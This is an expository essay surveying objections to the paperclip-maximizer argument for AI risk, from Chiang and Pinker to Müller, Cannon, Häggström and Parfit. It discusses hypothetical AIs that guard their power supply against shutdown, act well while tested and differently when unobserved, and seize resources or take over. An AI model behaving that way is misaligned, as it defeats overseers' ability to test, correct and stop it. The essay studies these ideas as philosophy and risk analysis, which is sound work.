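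If Chiang is right that ruthless businessmen imagine ruthless machines, the most aggressive founders should be the most worried. Gates and Musk are worried, but Zuckerberg isn't, even though his company's motto was "Move fast and break things", which Chiang calls a possible blueprint for a civilization-destroying AI. Chiang uses Zuckerberg's calm to show that the warnings are sincere, but doesn't notice that it is also some evidence against his account of where they come from.

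Alexander also objects that the idea came from outside the tech industry. It began with Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. If this is right, Silicon Valley didn't invent the idea, but founders may still have adopted it because it matched their experience, and nothing Alexander says rules this out. Testing this would require comparing how readily founders and, say, physicists believe the story, and neither he nor Chiang makes that comparison.

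O'Connell blames a way of thinking more than a way of doing business. In the mid-2010s he spent months in San Francisco, London and Oxford listening to people who feared AI. He didn't believe them, but he was fascinated by what their ideas revealed about the "rationalist mindset" then on the rise in Silicon Valley, which he thought could become a kind of madness when taken to extremes. This fits the history better than Chiang's version, since an Oxford philosopher can share a mindset with programmers without having run a startup. But like Chiang's, it is a diagnosis of the people who tell the story, and they could be right about AI even if their mindset is a little mad.

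### Whether the danger is imaginary

Suppose that Chiang is right about the psychology. Some invented numbers show how much would follow. You think there is a 10% chance that an AI like the one in the story is a real danger, and then you learn that many technologists are afraid of it. You reckon that there was a 90% chance they would fear it if the danger were real and a 30% chance if it weren't. Your estimate should rise to

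(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

Now Chiang persuades you that they would have feared it anyway, because of the companies they work in. You change the 30% to 90%, and the sum becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10%

Chiang gives you a reason to ignore what technologists believe, which returns you to your starting estimate of 10%. To justify a lower estimate, he would need an argument about machines. Alexander makes the same point with global warming. Hollywood celebrities speak out about it, and some awful things go on in Hollywood, but nobody should conclude from this that carbon dioxide doesn't warm the planet.

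He goes further and argues that the likeness between companies and AI makes the danger more credible. He sees both as "optimization processes", which push hard toward one measurable thing and neglect whatever the measure leaves out. He compares Chiang to someone who notices how much a fusion power plant would resemble a star, declares that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concludes that we will never have fusion power. If a mechanism already works in one place, that is some reason to expect it to work in another.

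The strength of this reason depends on how much of the mechanism carries over from companies to AI. A company neglects what its targets leave out partly because investors punish it for slowing down and partly because nobody in it feels responsible for the whole. An AI need not have investors or departments, so it would have to become indifferent to us in some other way, such as through the training failures Yudkowsky worries about. Alexander himself warns against taking the comparison too far.

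Chiang gives one reason for doubt that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. He says superintelligence is so poorly defined that we could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems too abstract for humans to understand. Alexander didn't address this, but one of his readers, commenting as MrBubu, pointed out that a mathematician who cared only about theorems, and had the power, would turn your atoms into more of its own brain to prove better ones, which is another example of instrumental convergence. The genie would be an exception, but someone would have to work out how to build it.

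Chiang's remark about moderation is harder to dismiss, because a machine could have the goal of making a million paperclips and no more. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that such a machine could never be quite certain it had reached the million, so it might keep using resources to recount them. But that is a problem only if the machine places value on even the smallest gain in certainty. A machine that needed to be only 99% sure might well count its paperclips twice and stop. The story rests on the assumption that the machine will maximize, and Chiang is entitled to ask why anyone found that assumption so natural.

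Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point of the essay. According to the commenter komponisto, Chiang was writing about capitalism and arguing that it is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is. On this reading, the essay can't be an argument that AI is safe, because Chiang's point is that capitalism is dangerous. Another reader, yodelyak, added that the most likely builders of a runaway AI are companies that care about almost nothing but money, so anyone worried about AI should want companies to behave better.

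They are right about most of the essay, which ends with a plea for companies to reconsider how they practice capitalism, but they are too kind to the rest of it. Chiang writes that the doomsayers' fears, however genuine, needn't reflect a real threat, and that we don't need to worry about Google's AI research division. Alexander had good reason to attack those claims. He called the comparison itself "a good point" and agreed that companies pursue money and don't care about the rest of what people value, but he didn't take up Chiang's plea for companies to change.

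Chiang made his case about companies best in the interview with Crockett, where he imagined an AI that does exactly what you tell it to do and asked whether you would want the oil company ExxonMobil to have it. He also imagined an AI that does what is best for the world even when its owners ask for something else, and doubted that any corporation would buy one. The paperclip story is about a machine that escapes control. Solving that problem completely could still leave us with a very powerful machine controlled by people we have reason to fear.

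His remark about Denmark works less well, because he was asked about superintelligence and mostly talked about unemployment. Generous unemployment benefits would make losing your job to a machine much less frightening, but they would not stop a paperclip maximizer from dismantling Denmark. A world run like Denmark might build such a machine later or more carefully if its companies were in less of a hurry, so capitalism could well be part of the danger.

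Stross also compares companies to AI, but his comparison gives a reason to worry more about AI, while Chiang's led him to worry less. Like Chiang, he mocks Musk for failing to see that his own companies are maximizers. He is at least as scornful as Chiang of predictions about superhuman AI, which he considers a reinvention of Christianity, and he sees little sign that humanlike, self-directed machines are on the way. But he treats the history of companies as evidence about how well we control powerful artificial things, and he finds that we do it slowly. By the time the European Union's rules on website cookies arrived in 2011, companies had plenty of other ways to track people. Uber had been operating for eight years when Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. Regulators also tend to come from the industries they regulate, because few other people understand them. Stross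 expects these controls to work even worse against "true AIs" that change too fast for the law to keep up.

### Data centres as paperclips

Newer versions of the argument tend to be about the AI industry itself. *Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the technology writer Nicholas Carr, who reads Bostrom's story as a fable about people making AIs. Carr suggests that we are the maximizers, madly harvesting the world's resources to improve AI. But the companies doing the harvesting want AI as a means to make money and will presumably stop if the money doesn't come, whereas a paperclip maximizer wants paperclips for their own sake.

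Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, also suggests one could see data centres as the present-day form of the story. But in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* he uses them to argue that intelligence isn't the same as power. Paperclip factories would need planning permission, and if there were too many, opponents would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers, much as people increasingly push back against data centres. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine would automatically get its way. But data centres belong to companies that have to apply for permits, while Bostrom was imagining a machine with no rival. Protests against data centres are weak evidence of whether a court could stop such a machine.

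In the Irish Times, O'Connell writes that he still doesn't believe in the apocalypse, but finds "some poetic truth" in it as a metaphor for capitalism, which treats human lives as raw material for profit. He adds that talk of extinction helps AI companies raise money, because a product that could kill everyone must also be able to do extraordinary things for its investors. That may be true even if the people warning of extinction are sincere. But it hardly explains why someone like Coxon, who saw about a 10% chance that AI would kill us all by the end of the decade, would give up his job over that risk.

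Doctorow goes further than O'Connell and offers a deal to people who fear AI. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow (2026) says he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so, though Walsh notes that AI recently solved one of the seven most challenging math problems known. The artificial lifeforms Doctorow fears are limited liability corporations, which he thinks have already escaped our control and taken over much of the state. After a public debate with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who wants an international consortium to build safe and open AI as a public good, Doctorow proposed that they start by building public alternatives to American technology companies' products. He expects beating the companies would leave nobody able to build dangerous AI. If he is wrong, he promises to help Bengio fight it.

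## Steven Pinker's argument that a brilliant machine would not misread its orders

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, agrees with Chiang that people who fear AI are projecting something onto it, but he blames evolution rather than capitalism. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that they "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Humans evolved by competing with each other, so our intelligence comes with a wish to dominate rivals and amass resources. Pinker sees no reason why a machine designed by engineers should have that wish.

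A paperclip maximizer does not seek to dominate anyone for its own sake, so Pinker has a separate argument against that story. It appeared in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and, almost word for word, in an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. In *We're told to fear robots*, an article he adapted from the book for Popular Science, Pinker compares the paperclip maximizer to the genie who grants three wishes and to King Midas, who regretted that everything he touched turned to gold. He also describes an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town, and another that is told to make people happy and puts them all on dopamine drips.

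Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting". The engineers would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet "so moronic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. The AI would have to be brilliant enough to work out how to transmute elements, yet stupid enough to cause havoc through basic misunderstandings.

Pinker argues that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means in context, so engineers couldn't build an intelligent machine and forget to add these abilities. He says a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the maitre d' over its head only in a television comedy. On his view, a machine that misread orders this badly would have little chance of outwitting humanity.

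### Loosemore's contradiction

Others had already complained that the story was incoherent. Yudkowsky had imagined a superintelligence that got its idea of happiness from a neural network trained to recognize smiling human faces. If the network also counted tiny molecular smiley faces as happy, the AI would cover the galaxy with them. In 2006 Bill Hibbard replied that this AI was clever enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human one.

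In a 2015 LessWrong essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore tried to show that such machines contradict themselves. His main example is the "Maverick Nanny", an AI with the goal of making humans happy, which decides to force everyone onto a dopamine drip. Its programmers protest that the plan results from a design error, but it carries on.

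Loosemore argues that an AI this intelligent would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to cut a long chain of reasoning short. If it still ignores the programmers, it must be treating its conclusion as beyond doubt, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". It would then believe that its reasoning is fallible while acting as if it were infallible. He adds that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence of a mistake has probably always done so, and asks how it could have become superintelligent.

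Some people who feared AI really did describe it as extremely powerful and extremely literal, which is the position Loosemore attacks. He quotes Muehlhauser and Helm, who in 2012 compared a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" that recognizes only precise rules and acts in ways that violate common sense.

But a commenter on the essay gave a reply that seems right. If programmers try to define benevolence and end up with a rule called B001, the AI may well realize that B001 isn't what humans mean by benevolence, but it will still maximize B001 because that is its goal. Loosemore answered that the commenter was only repeating the story that the essay had demolished.

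He conflates two kinds of error. If the Nanny has miscalculated how much the drips would raise B001, it has a reason to listen to its programmers, because its plan might fail. But if the programmers wrote down the wrong rule, the drips may still be the best way to maximize B001. An AI that doubted its own reasoning could check its calculations repeatedly and still fit the drips. Similarly, Yudkowsky's AI could know exactly how a smiley face differs from a human face and still have a goal that counts both.

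Loosemore's argument works better against a machine whose goal is to do whatever its programmers meant by some sentence, because their protests would be excellent evidence that it had misunderstood them. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI required to check its plans with its programmers might rewire their brains to make them say yes. Loosemore reasonably asks why it wouldn't check with them before doing the rewiring. An AI that gave enough priority to checking would do so, and Loosemore thought it would be trivial to design one.

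Pinker expected safer machines to work more like brains, with many weak constraints instead of a few explicit goals. Today's language models are neural networks, so they are closer to what he recommended than to the logical machines he criticized. This makes it less likely that one badly worded line of code will cause a disaster, but it also means that programmers can't find the machine's goals by reading its code.

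### One order, two failures

Suppose an office manager tells an AI, "Make sure we don't run out of paperclips before the conference." The office uses two boxes a week and the conference is three weeks away, so ten boxes would be plenty, but the next morning a truck arrives with 50,000.

The AI may have misread her, taking "make sure" to mean that she wanted the lowest possible risk of running out, whatever the consequences. Or it may have understood her perfectly but had a different goal. Perhaps its developers trained it in simulated warehouses, where it lost points whenever a shelf was empty, and it learned to pursue full shelves for their own sake.

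| | The AI misreads the order | The AI has another goal |
|---|---|---|
| What it thinks she wants | No risk of running out, at any cost | About ten boxes |
| What it wants | To do what she wants | As much stock as possible |
| What it learns when she complains | That it misunderstood her | Nothing about paperclips that it didn't know |
| What it does next | Sends the extra boxes back | Keeps them, if it can |
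| Would greater intelligence help her? | Yes | Not by itself |

Pinker has a strong argument that AIs should misread their orders less often as they become more powerful, because a more intelligent AI should be better at working out what people mean. But his argument doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is full shelves. Greater intelligence might even help that AI cause more trouble, because it could predict which orders the manager would check. It would order ten boxes while she was watching and 50,000 when she went on vacation. Yudkowsky says he had this kind of failure in mind all along.

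People do this too. A waiter may understand perfectly well that you want tap water and bring you the expensive bottle anyway.

Pinker can hardly object to the idea of a machine that understands an order and has no wish to carry it out, because he himself separates goals from intelligence. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay for *Possible Minds*, he writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is different from wanting something. He uses this to argue that a superintelligence needn't want to conquer us. By the same reasoning, it needn't want to help us, even if it knows exactly what help we would like. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Pinker called the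 orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence.

Pinker deserves credit for arguing that an intelligent machine would understand what its orders meant. In the 2020 debate, he complained that a digital assistant asked for nearby fast food restaurants other than McDonald's would list nearby McDonald's. Today's language models seldom have trouble with a request like that. They usually grasp what ordinary requests mean, including what people leave unsaid, and nobody had to program in each unstated exception. The example of an AI that takes orders too literally is now less convincing, and people who still use it to explain the danger of AI weaken their case. Pinker's forecast was less accurate than his theory, since he thought that systems trained on associations had in some ways already "hit the wall".

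But better understanding hasn't made the models reliably obedient. Researchers have since recorded cases in which an AI could describe what its users wanted but did something else.

### Power as a means

Häggström was particularly annoyed that Pinker kept responding to the wrong fear. At a panel discussion in Brussels in October 2017, Häggström explained the difference between final and instrumental goals. Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, recalls that only minutes later Pinker made a mistake this explanation should have prevented, since an AI could seek power as a means to something else without loving it as an alpha male does. A reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to another skeptic, Michael Shermer, draws an analogy with the threat humans pose to ant colonies, in which people who build a parking lot over an ants' nest are not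 trying to dominate the ants.

By 2020 Pinker was addressing this argument directly, at least as it applies to self-preservation. He argued that complex systems don't necessarily try to survive. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings you because evolution programmed it to protect its colony.

The examples are correct, but they don't refute Omohundro's argument that a machine with a goal usually has to stay on to achieve it. An iPhone makes no plans, so it can't pursue survival as a means to a goal. If Omohundro is right, an agent that cared only about its colony would behave as the bee does. A paperclip maximizer would also destroy itself if it expected that to lead to more paperclips.

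### Would more goals help?

Pinker also claimed that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog Why Evolution Is True, Pinker says that nobody would ever build a machine only to make paperclips, and that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard. An AI with one goal, he writes, is "certainly A, but it is not in the least bit I". In the debate with Russell, he added that we don't design cars only to reach a destination as fast as possible, but also give them brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

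Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a "red herring". A machine with many goals still has to combine them into a single ranking of possible futures before it can choose one. If the ranking leaves out something we care about, the machine will typically push that thing to an extreme whenever doing so helps it achieve the goals that were included.

Suppose that an AI runs a paperclip factory and has three goals: high sales, low costs and few injuries. It scores each plan in dollars:

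score = sales − costs − 1,000,000 × injuries

The factory produces 500 tons of waste a year. Treating the waste costs $200 a ton, and dumping it in the river costs nothing. The AI therefore raises its score by $200 for each ton it dumps, or $100,000 if it dumps all 500. It may balance sales, costs and injuries better than any human manager, but it will still poison the river. If its designers had included a penalty of $300 for each ton dumped, dumping would lower the score by $100 a ton compared with treatment, and the AI would treat all the waste.

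A careful designer would remember the river, but Russell worries about the things nobody remembers because no one has ever had to argue about them. He points out that the color of the sky isn't on any list of human values, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

An intelligent AI would know we like the sky blue, as Pinker could reply, but it would also need to care. Russell accused him of using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as we would wish, and the accusation has some merit. A car has a muffler because the people who designed it, or the governments that regulate them, cared about noise. The muffler is good evidence that engineers have several goals, but not that a machine with the wrong goals would be bad at achieving them.

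When Russell challenged Pinker to write down the correct goals, Pinker instead said that the scare stories all involve a single goal and that no system can have zero risk. Pinker is right that the paperclip story makes the problem look sillier than it is. Russell proposes an AI that knows it doesn't know what humans want, and so has a reason to find out. He admits that this has its own problems, because such an AI might change what people want rather than serve their existing wishes.

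### Testing it first

Pinker also argues that engineers would have to be idiots to give an untested machine control of the world. His best evidence is the safety record he cites in *Possible Minds*, where he writes that deaths from industrial, domestic and transportation accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their highs in the first half of the 20th century. Engineers and governments studied the accidents and changed their designs and regulations. He thinks it absurd to suppose that they would suddenly forget what they had learned and hand the planet to a new machine.

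This is a good reason to expect that developers will test their AIs and fix many faults. But engineers made cars safer by learning from many crashes, and nobody could learn from an AI failure that killed everyone. Russell also doubts that tests can cover enough cases. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a bug that caused errors in some calculations. To test a superintelligence properly, you would have to simulate everything it might do to the world.

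The two AIs in the office would also respond differently to testing. The AI that misreads orders will misread them during the test, so its developers have a good chance of noticing. The AI whose goal is full shelves understands what the testers hope to see. If it can tell it is being tested, it has a reason to order ten boxes and wait until the test is over to fill the shelves.

Pinker also appealed to expert opinion, listing Russell among AI researchers who aren't worried. In *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, an essay for Salon, Torres (2019), who studies existential risk, attacked the book for misleading claims and objected that Russell does worry about badly designed AI. Pinker replied in his letter to Coyne that the article in question also gave reasons for optimism. He accused Russell of a "two-step" in which he imagines an outlandish technology without safeguards and then announces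 that we need safeguards.

Torres was right about Russell, who has said plainly that he considers the risks serious. But Russell also told Pinker that he didn't think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected some early warnings, after which people would either make the technology safe or severely restrict it. He defended the two-step as ordinary safety engineering. Someone has to ask, preferably before a reactor is built, what would happen if its molten sodium touched water. Pinker agreed that engineers should anticipate failures, and conceded that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". He still thought that turning people into paperclips was too far-fetched to be worth anticipating.

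Pinker's deeper concern is that people can worry about only so many things. In a version of his chapter for The Globe and Mail, he likens the fear of AI to the panic over the Y2K bug. The world spent about $100 billion preparing for the bug, which did little harm even in countries that hadn't prepared. He told Russell that if any conceivable threat to the species deserves our attention, we should also guard against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if we were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding them, somebody ought to ask whether that was a good idea.

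## Müller and Cannon's argument that the scenario uses two meanings of intelligence

Russell accused Pinker of building good behavior into the word "intelligent". The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear AI have trouble with the same word. They reduce the case for fearing something like the paperclip maximizer to two premises and a conclusion:

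1. We may well build a superintelligent AI, and we would be unable to control it.
2. An AI of any level of intelligence could have any goal.
3. So a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity.

Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on some meaning of "intelligence", but that no single meaning makes both true. One could argue in the same way that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark.

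In the forecast that we will build a superintelligence, "intelligence" means general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, including reasoning about which goals are good. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals one has. Bostrom (2012) says in *The Superintelligent Will* that by "intelligence" he means roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning". A machine with only that capacity could work out how to make more paperclips but not whether it should make them.

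Müller and Cannon make the most careful version of the charge that anything so clever would see that its goal is pointless. Chiang relied on what ordinary adults do, whereas they rely on Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains. Ethics is a domain, and some people are better at it than others, so a superintelligence should be better at it than any of us. It would be odd if such a machine couldn't work out what most children know, that turning people into paperclips is wrong.

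### Trying one meaning throughout

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using general intelligence in both premises. The orthogonality thesis then becomes the claim that a mind could be brilliant at everything, including ethics, and still have any goal at all. They find this hard to believe, because a superintelligence should be able to reflect on its goals at least as well as a person can. A woman whose parents had raised her to count grains of sand could ask herself whether that was a good way to spend her life, and might decide to do something else.

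Müller and Cannon then read "intelligence" as instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, already plays better than any human, and nobody expects it to take over the world. It has no information about anything except the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, that more computing power would help, and perhaps that killing its opponent would keep them from making good moves.

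Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider "frame", where a frame is whatever a thinker currently treats as relevant. An adult playing chess with a small child moves to a wider frame when she decides to let the child win, because the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves. A machine that can think about power stations as well as Go is starting to look generally intelligent, so it is unclear why it would stop before asking whether winning at Go matters. Müller and Cannon say that drawing the line there "seems to be arbitrary".

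Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to follow orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. She may choose to lose a battle to win the war.

The example of the general better supports the other side. She gives up the battle to help win the war, which is instrumental reasoning with a very wide frame. She might also ask whether her country should be fighting at all, but only because she cares about justice or her soldiers. A general who cared only about winning could be just as good a strategist. So it is natural for a machine's thinking to change its plans but not its goal. The machine will act on thoughts that help it achieve that goal, and it has no reason to act on others.

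### The thoughts of a Go machine

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program called AlphaGo+++ and list fourteen thoughts it might have. According to them, people who fear AI assume that the first four, which include robbing a bank to bribe an opponent, are accessible to the machine. The other ten, most of them about ethics, are supposed to be inaccessible. Here are some of the fourteen, with what a superintelligence that cared only about Go might do about them:

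| Thought | Does it help the machine win? | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Yes | Guards its power supply |
| I could win by bribing my opponent | Yes | Robs a bank |
| World domination may violate people's rights | Yes, because people who think so will resist | Prepares for resistance |
| Some things matter more than my winning at Go | No | Keeps playing |

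Häggström replies that "accessible" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the machine can consider whether a thought is true, or that it can also conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence could consider all fourteen thoughts, since we can. Whether it would accept them depends on whether they are true, because greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon consists of green cheese.

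One of the thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström says that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone would leave its number of wins unchanged, doing so has zero utility, and the machine is right to reject the thought.

This reply is a bit too clever, because the thought is obviously about ethics and a superintelligence would know that. Häggström gives a better reply by supposing that "negative utility" means less pleasure and more suffering, or more violations of the Ten Commandments. The machine could then agree that killing everyone has negative utility and answer, "Yes, but so what, I care about winning Go games".

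He concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he can't think of any kind of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. Even ethical reasoning can help make paperclips. For example, a paperclip maximizer might become the world's leading expert on ethics to persuade a committee of bishops to let it build a factory.

The philosopher Leonard Dung reaches a similar conclusion in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, while granting that a superintelligence would excel at ethics. It might write the world's best ethics papers without wanting to follow their advice. If so, both premises can use general intelligence. Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom explains "intelligence" in two ways, but his argument seems to work with either meaning.

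Cannon invited criticism on the forum LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, and one commenter replied with a story. In it, you learn that everyone you see is an unconscious character in a simulation, and that the real human race, including your children, is in a secret prison. You are playing a game of Go in the simulation, and unless you win, the prisoners will be tortured forever. You would bribe your opponent without hesitation, make sure that nobody switched you off, and take over the simulated world if that improved your chances, and you would think a character was mad if he told you that some things matter more than winning at Go.

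The story shows that someone who understands ethics perfectly well could have all four of the dangerous thoughts and dismiss many of the others. But you would be doing all this for your children, so it leaves open whether anyone could care about Go for its own sake.

In the same discussion, Müller and Cannon said that a critic need only accept that the ethical thoughts on their list are worth considering, not agree with them. They said that the orthogonality thesis, as they interpret it, rules out considering those thoughts. Another commenter answered that agents can consider whatever they like without being moved by it, which is surely what Bostrom meant.

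### Knowing and caring

Müller and Cannon anticipate the reply that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. They ask whether this is possible, and whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous. But a paperclip maximizer is strongly motivated to make paperclips and lacks only moral motivation.

Whether someone can know what is right and not care depends partly on how beliefs relate to desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), perhaps the dominant view is still the Humean theory, which holds that no belief can lead anyone to act without a desire. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires lead us to change the world to fit them. Suppose you believe there are ten boxes of paperclips in the cupboard, and then you count nine. You should change your belief. But if you want there to be ten, there is nothing wrong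 with your desire, and you may go out and buy another box. If the Humean theory is right, a superintelligence could believe every truth and not want anything as a result.

Moral judgments may be a special case. Moral internalists believe that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motive with it. Externalists think that motivation also requires a separate desire, such as the desire to be a good person. Most people have this desire, but a machine might not.

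If a friend convinces you that it is wrong to eat octopus, we would expect you to become less keen to order it. Internalists such as Michael Smith argue that their view best explains why people's motives follow their moral opinions so reliably. Externalists answer that a widespread desire to be good would explain it just as well.

Externalists can also point to people who seem to make moral judgments without acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has helped the sick and poor for twenty years and decides she has done enough. She still thinks she ought to help them but no longer feels any urge to. She isn't depressed, and she knows what "ought" means.

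There may also be real cases. The philosopher Adina Roskies pointed to patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, at the front of the brain. They do well on intelligence tests and reason about moral questions at a normal level, but they often fail to act on their answers. They also lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli, which Roskies takes as evidence that they lack the motive. Internalists reply that these patients may have lost their moral concepts and may call an act "wrong" only in the sense that other people call it wrong.

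This reply saves internalism but gives us no protection from a machine. Dung points out that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what intelligent beings will do. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitating, a strict internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks "is not comforting."

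Internalists also don't usually claim that the moral motive prevails. If a machine's desire for paperclips has a strength of 1,000, and judging murder to be wrong gives it a motive of strength 10 to leave us alone, it will still kill us to make paperclips. Philosophers today almost universally reject the idea that moral motives ordinarily override all others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

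For this reason, Bostrom says that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to outweigh them. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs of that kind, or work so differently from us that it has nothing we would recognize as beliefs and desires.

### Pain on a Tuesday

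Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. If no goal is contrary to reason, we can't call a paperclip maximizer irrational for wanting paperclips. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit tried to show that Hume was wrong. His most famous example is a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on future Tuesdays.

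The man cares about the rest of his future in the normal way. But if he needs an operation, he will choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he will be the one in pain, and that he will mind it very much when the day comes. He also knows that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. No false belief explains his choice. Parfit still considers it irrational, because the agony being on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

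The philosopher Sharon Street defended a version of this man who becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and so doesn't really suffer. A blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), replies that this changes the example. Suppose he must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when we will trick him into believing it is Wednesday so that he feels all of it. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as before.

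A moral realist, who believes in objective moral truths, can apply the example to machines. If a preference can be irrational without resting on a factual mistake, so can a final goal, and it is hard to think of a more arbitrary goal than making paperclips. A fully rational mind would see this, just as we see that it doesn't matter whether pain falls on a Tuesday, and would pursue something worthwhile instead. A machine might be able to discover truths about value even though nobody can see or touch them, because the same is true of mathematical truths, and a machine would need to know many of those to take over the world.

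Much depends on what "fully rational" means. Bostrom is willing to grant that the man with the Tuesday operation is irrational, but denies that this makes him unintelligent. The man could still find the best surgeon in the country, negotiate an excellent price and persuade the receptionist to free up a Tuesday slot. A paperclip maximizer might be irrational in the same way and still know how to build the factories that would kill us.

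Parfit considered the suggestion that people who knew the facts and were thinking clearly would never have irrational desires, and said that whether this is true "is hard to predict". In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he sided with the externalists. He said a woman might be so depressed that she cares about nothing, yet still believe that she has a reason to act because she will regret it later if she doesn't. Although Parfit argued that some goals are irrational, he didn't think that recognizing a reason would necessarily give anyone a motive to change.

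The Tuesday example also makes the change look easier than it would be for a paperclip maximizer. The man already cares about his pain on the other six days, so a friend could ask him what makes Tuesday different, whereas the maximizer doesn't care about anyone's pain on any day. A closer equivalent would be a machine that wanted paperclips but ignored any it made on Tuesdays. Someone might well convince that machine that its goal was arbitrary and get it to work on Tuesdays too.

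### What would make the charge succeed

Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order would make a paperclip maximizer give up its goal, but not necessarily spare us. For that, a moral realist needs all of these claims to be true:

1. Some goals are objectively better than others.
2. Any AI intelligent enough to take over the world would discover which goals are better, and would do so in time.
3. Discovering this would necessarily give it a motive to pursue them.
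4. This motive would be stronger than its desire for paperclips.
5. The better goals would require it to keep us alive.

Many experts accept some of this. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists, philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned toward moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, the share of metaethicists who held both would be

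0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 27%

Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower. Even a metaethicist who holds both views can deny that the moral motive would be the stronger one.

Müller and Cannon give the most support to the claim that a superintelligence would discover moral truths, since it is hard to see why a machine better than us at physics, politics and psychology would be hopeless at ethics. But it might pursue other goals before it considers ethics. A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* imagined a machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with supercomputers and proves every possible theorem about Go. Thirty million years later, it stops to reflect and thinks, "I guess Go doesn't matter after all, oops".

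It is also uncertain whether objective morality would favor human survival. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse this. Häggström considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A machine compelled to obey it would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which human brains are far from doing. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which we would keep the Milky Way and give up nearly everything else, about a hundred billion galaxies, but a perfectly moral machine might not agree to it.

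Häggström adds that a small chance of being wrong about moral philosophy is enough to keep the danger alive. Suppose you think there is a 10% risk of catastrophe if moral truths wouldn't restrain a superintelligence, and no risk if they would. If you are 25% confident that they would, the risk is

0.75 × 10% = 7.5%

To get it below 0.1%, you would have to be more than 99% confident in all five claims together. Müller and Cannon don't ask for such confidence. They admit they may have made a mistake, say the risk is worth investigating, and accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage.

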